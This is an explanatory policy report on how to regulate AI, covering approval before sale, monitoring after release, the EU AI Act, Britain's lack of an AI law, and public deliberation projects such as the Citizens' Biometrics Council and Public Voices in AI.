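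The comparison with medical devices is weakest at the first approval. The FDA can check whether a vein-finding device works, but a foundation model has no single task to check. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, thinks the FDA's approach fits finished applications best, and that listing a base model's possible harms in advance may be impossible. It suggests looking instead at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. Stein and Dunlop acknowledged much of this and warned that the FDA judges products in narrow settings, that the cost of compliance could favour large companies, and that regulators might depend too much on industry's expertise.

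Another difficulty is that, by their own account, only about 2% of medical software falls into the FDA's highest risk class, which they took as their model. They also note that the FDA tolerates more uncertainty before sale for medical software in general than for drugs, and relies more on monitoring afterwards. An approval gate for every foundation model would therefore be stricter than the FDA's usual treatment of software. Seven months later, the institute's study of testing ranked licensing as the least workable use of current tests.

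The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds the legal objection that AI models produce speech, so requiring official approval first may breach the US constitution. It instead proposes voluntary testing, shared information and quick responses to specific threats. The constitutional objection does not apply in Europe, and Birtwistle and Dunlop thought voluntary testing had failed.

### Monitoring after sale

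Companies can also cheat a single check, as Volkswagen did with cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. In *Safe beyond sale*, published on 28 June, Stein and Dunlop (2024) proposed that governments collect three kinds of information on AI after its release.

The first is who uses a model. A cloud company or developer knows which firms build on it and in which industries, and a regulator could use this to spot a model that many hospitals or power companies depend on. The second is how people use the model, including misuse and malfunctions. The firms that run the applications can see this best. The third is what harm follows, and some of that information comes from the people affected, such as a job applicant who suspects that a program rejected her because of her name. A regulator needs to connect all three. For example, a hundred complaints about one hiring tool could mean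 that the tool is bad or just that it is popular, and the regulator would need figures on its use to tell which.

Stein and Dunlop pointed out that sharing commercial data with the state is not new, since Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives anonymised payment data from card companies. But chatbot conversations are more private than totals of card payments, and they warned that government scanning of chats would threaten political freedom. One option they raised was to monitor only businesses that use autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. Drawing on other fields, they noted that accident investigation has sharply cut transport deaths, but only in rich countries, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when a set response follows each report.

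*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, October 2024) developed the idea of linking the three kinds of information so that researchers could trace an effect on society back to a particular use of AI. Such monitoring is easier to defend than approval before sale because it doesn't require anyone to predict every use, but some people are harmed before the regulator learns anything.

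### The AI Act since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that from August 2026 companies would have to answer the Office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. The Act also lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

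The Office has the "hands" that Birtwistle found missing in Britain, but it is small. It had just over 140 staff, about 40 of whom worked on AI safety. Britain's nuclear safety regulator has around 700 staff, and the 2023 briefing had argued that an EU body for AI should have far more funding than that regulator.

The main delay concerns high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The amending law sets the binding dates. In the example of the CV program, the developer of the underlying model has duties now, while the firm that sells the program would have longer to prepare.

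### Britain without an AI law

Britain had no AI act in December 2026, and the government had no bill for one before Parliament. Birtwistle had told the human rights committee that the promised bill was running late and would probably be very narrow. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the King's Speech of 13 May, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, included no AI bill. The speech did include a bill to let companies test new products, including AI, under controlled conditions. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported that a government spokesperson conceded in September that existing law might not always be enough. Its *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that by December the government's priority was an international agreement, which ministers hoped to pursue while Britain held the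 G20 presidency in 2027.

Ministers did seek some powers through a cyber security bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a clause that the government had added to its proposals for the bill in October. It would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause was still a proposal when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The ten gaps it listed included the lack of legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports and halt a release. Birtwistle had made much the same complaint almost three years earlier.

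The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new AI law on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that his main reason was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. He also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, and officials feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. Others object to safety rules more broadly, including the US vice-president, JD Vance, who said in a speech quoted by Fortune that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The British government's older argument is that a general AI law is unnecessary because laws on data protection, product safety, employment and competition already apply.

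Birtwistle answers the last of these arguments best. Existing laws mostly bind the firms that use AI, so a duty on model developers would fill a gap and duplicate little. On innovation, he told the human rights committee that the choice between no rules and a heavy rulebook was false, and that people trust aircraft and medicines because regulators check them. He also said that small businesses in Brussels wanted somebody to tell them what was allowed. In January 2024 he claimed that research shows many cases of regulation helping innovation, but he gave no examples.

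Reynolds's fear of losing access is harder to answer. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, says that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU has done so, and Birtwistle told the human rights committee that almost all the major AI companies had signed up to its special rules for powerful models, presumably meaning the code of practice. But the EU has about 450 million people and Britain fewer than 70 million, so a company would give up much less by leaving Britain. Birtwistle suggested a reserve power to remove dangerous products, which would give companies less reason to leave than compulsory approval before every release. That power would not guarantee AISI the early access it now gets by consent, so the October clause on inspection and testing matters more to AISI than a general AI act might.

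## Public deliberation on data and AI

The survey that Birtwistle described to the human rights committee showed that most people would feel more comfortable with AI if it were regulated, but it could not show which uses they would accept or on what terms. At the Ada Lovelace Institute, Reema Patel worked to find this out by giving members of the public time to study a subject, question experts and argue with each other before asking for their verdict.

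### The case for informed judgement

Patel was the lead author of the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship*, published on 7 September 2021. Aidan Peppin, Valentina Pavel, Jenny Brennan, Imogen Parker and Cansu Safak also made substantial contributions. They argued that to use people's data, an organisation needs both legal permission and legitimacy, by which they meant broad public support for what it does.

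One of their examples was a planned "smart" district in Toronto. Waterfront Toronto, a public body, partnered with Sidewalk Labs, an affiliate of Google. The plans included a trust to look after the data, but this did not reassure the public. Patel and her co-authors thought Waterfront Toronto could have asked people what they expected before agreeing to the partnership. Sidewalk Labs blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic when it withdrew in 2020, so public opposition may not have been what ended the project.

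The paper also questions whether individual consent is enough. A person who clicks "accept" can't negotiate, and has little reason to think about how the decision affects anyone else. A group that deliberates can weigh the benefits and harms for everybody. The paper proposes deliberation as an addition to legal rights over data, not a replacement for them.

Deliberations and opinion polls serve different purposes. In 2019 the institute surveyed 4,000 adults in the UK about facial recognition, and 55% wanted the government to limit police use of it. A well-run survey can estimate what the whole population thinks, but many respondents will never have considered the subject before. Fifty people in a deliberation are too few for a good estimate, since even a random sample of that size could be out by 14 percentage points in either direction. But they can explain their reasons, change their minds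 and work out conditions that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire.

### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

The institute's main attempt at public deliberation on data and AI was the Citizens' Biometrics Council, which met between February and October 2020. Peppin (2021) wrote up the results in *The Citizens' Biometrics Council*, with contributions from Patel and Parker. According to Walter's *Making Data and AI Work for People and Society. With Reema Patel*, Patel led the institute's research on public attitudes and deliberation at the time. The Council was therefore part of her programme, but it is unclear how much of it she designed.

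Members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council had to decide "what is or isn't OK when it comes to the use of biometric technologies". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How to make a Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021) explains that the organisers thought a citizens' jury of 20 to 30 people might be too small for such a wide subject, and an assembly of 100 might lose focus. They settled on 60 people, half from the Bristol area and half from around Manchester.

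Hopkins Van Mil, a firm that runs public dialogues, recruited the members through a market research agency. It looked for a mix of ages, ethnicities, social backgrounds and attitudes to data, among other things, and included extra people from groups that biometric systems might harm most. The organisers paid members for each workshop. Some members dropped out during the pandemic and others replaced them, leaving 50 who attended most of the sessions.

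The organisers also held separate meetings with people from ethnic minorities, disabled people and LGBTQI+ people, in groups of seven to twelve. These groups suggested topics beforehand and commented on the findings afterwards. At least one person from each also sat on the Council. Even so, the LGBTQI+ group felt the Council had talked more about racism than about prejudice against gay and transgender people.

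Each half of the Council was to meet for three weekends, but the first lockdown began midway, so the remaining sessions moved online. The two halves held 60 hours of workshops in total, so each member probably attended about 30. Speakers came from the Metropolitan Police, the campaign group Big Brother Watch, companies that sell biometric systems, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK. Elliot Jones spoke for the institute, four years before he co-wrote its study of AI testing.

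After the talks, facilitators led discussions in small groups. Several speakers asked what would happen if the technology became perfectly accurate, which would also make it a more powerful tool for surveillance. Most members thought it would need safeguards however accurate it became. They found consent harder to settle. Some members said that if websites had to ask before using cookies, companies should have to ask before scanning faces. Others pointed out that criminals would opt out of police cameras. Some concluded that shops and gyms should get each person's consent, while uses for public safety would need public debate and strong oversight.

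The members wrote their recommendations in small groups, and the organisers did not ask the whole Council to agree on them. The institute counts 30 recommendations, though its published list has 31 entries, including some repeats. Members called for a Biometrics Act with penalties that could include prison, an independent body that could license uses of biometric data, and no large-scale use until the law was in place. They wanted companies to delete a customer's data when the customer left.

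Some of the recommendations conflict. One is for 99% accuracy in police systems and at least 95% elsewhere, while another is for 100%. None of these figures would work as a legal standard unless the law defined what counts as an error. A camera that wrongly matched 1% of passers-by to a watchlist would produce 500 false alarms a day at a station with 50,000 daily passengers. The recommendations are more useful as evidence of what informed people worry about than as a draft law.

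### What officials did with the recommendations

No public body had commissioned the Council, so none had promised to respond to it. The institute warned members that it could only take their conclusions to people with the power to act. The closest thing to an official response came from the ICO, which was drafting guidance on biometric data and asked to hear from the members again. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) describes the three online workshops that followed in November 2022, after Patel had left. The institute did not publish the results until August 2023.

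Thirty-two of the original members accepted the invitation within 48 hours, and 30 took part and were paid £130 each. They were pleased that the ICO's proposals covered fairness, consent and transparency, but many doubted that it could enforce them. Some said that a fine of a few million pounds would mean little to a very large company. Others wanted a public register of biometric systems because they could not see how else the ICO would find out who was using them. When the organisers asked whether binding rules or advisory guidance mattered more, 25 of 29 members chose binding rules.

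The ICO (2024) published its final guidance on recognising people from biometric data on 23 February, and said it had listened to the views of the Council, among others. But the ICO's formal summary of its public consultation does not mention the Council. It covers 49 responses, 31 of them from employers, suppliers and professional or trade associations, and leaves any change in legal duties to Parliament. The members had therefore influenced, at most, the wording of guidance, though most of them wanted rules. In a February 2026 update to *ICO Unveils Guidance on Lawful Biometric Recognition*, Werner (2024) added that the guidance was still in force but under review because of a new data law.

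The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public Participation & Research* also credits the Council's evidence with informing the EU's AI Act and a British data bill. That bill never became law, and the claim about the AI Act is hard to check. In May 2025, four years after the Council reported, the institute was still asking for a biometrics law and an independent regulator.

### Who shapes the result, and who has to listen

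People who start out knowing little about a subject depend on whoever chooses the speakers and the reading, so critics of citizens' juries argue that organisers and experts can steer the conclusions, even without meaning to. There were some grounds for suspecting this of the Council. Three members of the oversight group that advised on its evidence, from the ICO, the Metropolitan Police and the identity company Yoti, also spoke to the Council as experts. The institute itself had called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, and the Council's recommendations largely suited that position.

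The institute replies that neutral material doesn't exist, because even a summary involves choices. It tried to balance the speakers and let members question everything they heard. The 2022 workshops offer some support for this, because ICO staff presented their plans for guidance in person and most members still said that rules mattered more. Members were evidently willing to disagree with the experts, though the 2020 sessions may have shaped their preference for rules. A stronger but expensive check would be to have different organisers run a second council with different speakers and compare the results.

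The complaint that governments can ignore public deliberation is harder to answer. In *What do the public think about AI?*, Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia (2023) noted doubts about whether officials were able or willing to take the results seriously. They warned that consulting the public only as a formality makes decisions less trustworthy. Participants who give up several weekends and hear nothing back may well become more cynical.

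It is reasonable for a council to have only an advisory role, because nobody elected its members and ministers have to consider costs that the members may not have discussed. But officials could still have a duty to respond to its recommendations. British courts already expect something similar when public bodies consult people. Under the Gunning principles, a body must consult while its plans are still open, provide enough information and time, and consider the responses conscientiously. A government that commissioned a citizens' council could promise at the outset to publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting each recommendation.

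### Five levels of involvement

Patel's 2021 report is mainly about how much power the public should have. Its framework adapts the "ladder of citizen participation" that Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning, published in 1969. Patel and her co-authors drew on more than 100 cases to describe the framework's five levels.

| Level | What people can do | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
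| Inform | Find out how an organisation uses data | Public registers of the algorithms that Amsterdam and Helsinki use in city services | Non-specialists may not be able to make use of the information |
| Consult | Give their views | CityVerve, a project that put networked sensors around Manchester and drew 1,000 people to workshops | Organisers may go ahead with their original plan |
| Involve | Deliberate and give advice | Citizens' conferences run by the Danish Board of Technology | Slow and expensive |
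| Collaborate | Help to negotiate the terms | A Wellcome Trust pilot of a mental health databank, with young people in India, South Africa and the UK | Few tested examples |
| Empower | Make the decisions | Salus Coop, a health data cooperative in Barcelona | Hard to finance, and demanding for members |

The Citizens' Biometrics Council belongs on the middle level, with the Danish conferences, but the Danish board had a firmer position. It had a legal duty to inform citizens and politicians about new technology, and its citizens' reports went directly to parliament, which endorsed their advice against public funding for food irradiation and genetic modification. Denmark abolished the board by law in 2011, when politicians were no longer willing to fund it, and a foundation without that legal duty took over.

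Salus gives people much more direct control. Its members wrote a licence that lets researchers use their data only for non-commercial health research and requires them to share the results for free. Members can withdraw or change their terms at any time. But the cooperative represents only people with the time and confidence to join, while anyone can look at Amsterdam's register. A higher level of participation therefore gives more power to those who take part, but doesn't necessarily lead to a fairer result for everyone else.

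By 2021 the authors had found no successful pilot that built deliberation into the running of a data-sharing partnership. *Participatory and inclusive data stewardship* (Field Reid and Modhvadia, 2024), with a foreword by Patel, reviewed what had happened since.

### Public participation inside AI companies

Most of the framework's examples come from public bodies and charities, but companies build the most widely used AI systems. In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin, Strait and Brennan (2023) asked whether those companies involved the public at all. According to the paper, Groves, Peppin and Brennan did the interviewing.

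The researchers interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at commercial AI laboratories, from start-ups to large companies, and three were outside specialists. The researchers had sent 47 personal invitations, and many of those who accepted were already interested in public participation.

The interviewees could list methods such as citizens' juries, but few had used them. They most often mentioned consulting outsiders, usually experts, about a product's design or usability. Groves and colleagues concluded that the industry probably made little use of public participation. The choice of interviewees strengthens this conclusion, since enthusiasts should be the first to know of examples, although some may have kept quiet about confidential projects.

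The interviewees described several obstacles to public participation. It cost a lot, its benefits were hard to measure, nobody in particular was responsible for it, and companies saw no advantage in publishing what they had learned. Several interviewees worried about exploiting the people they consulted. One recalled a project team being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Companies that did involve the public gave participants no power over decisions.

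General-purpose models can be harder for the public to discuss than particular products, because people who test a product can see how it might affect them. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company did not find it useful. Members of the Biometrics Council reached general principles by arguing about gyms, banks and police watchlists. A company could similarly ask people about a few likely uses of a model, though it would miss the uses that nobody had foreseen.

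Most interviewees thought regulation could give companies a reason to involve the public, though one expected companies to look for ways around it. Two pointed to patient involvement in the FDA's process for medical devices, which Stein and Dunlop later used as their model for approving AI.

### Public Voices in AI

Patel returned to these questions in Public Voices in AI, a year-long project in 2024 and 2025. The partners were the Digital Good Network at the University of Sheffield, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, University College London and Patel's own firm, Elgon Social Research. Responsible AI UK, a research programme, helped fund the project. According to the University of Sheffield's *Public Voices in AI*, community-run organisations helped the team reach people who are harmed by AI or tend to be overlooked by researchers.

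Susan Oman and Sara Cannizzaro did the project's evidence review, so its findings are theirs more than Patel's. They collected 320 pieces of evidence on public attitudes to AI and examined who had asked the questions, whom they had asked, how and why. Oman presented the results in Parliament on 26 March 2025. In *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions*, she reports that researchers who are positive about AI tend to find that the public is too, while critics tend to find that the public is worried.

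Some of this could come from the choice of subject. In a 2023 survey that Field Reid and colleagues cite, nine in ten people saw a benefit in using AI to detect the risk of cancer, but 55% were concerned about virtual healthcare assistants. But Oman found the same pattern within single subjects such as facial recognition, so the way researchers choose participants and word their questions probably matters as well. Critics of citizens' juries complain that organisers influence results in the same way, and the review suggests that this applies to surveys too.

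The review also found what Oman calls "inclusion washing", in which researchers approach a particular group to give the impression that the group approves of a technology. In her example, researchers reported that Black women supported using AI to diagnose breast cancer. They had spoken only to Black women and worded their questions in a way that made that result likely. A health service that relied on the finding might buy a system believing that it had the support of women whom doctors already misdiagnose too often.

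Oman recommends that researchers include overlooked people, adapt their questions to different needs, and analyse how answers vary between groups. She also recommends that they report inequalities, explain differing views clearly in their recommendations, and consider whether the work serves the people who took part. She gives the example of a finding that men and people who feel competent with technology are more comfortable with AI. A minister might respond by paying for computer lessons, but other people's discomfort may come from unequal treatment, which lessons would not change. A panel of members of the public advised on the review and suggested the online comic that the team commissioned to explain the findings.
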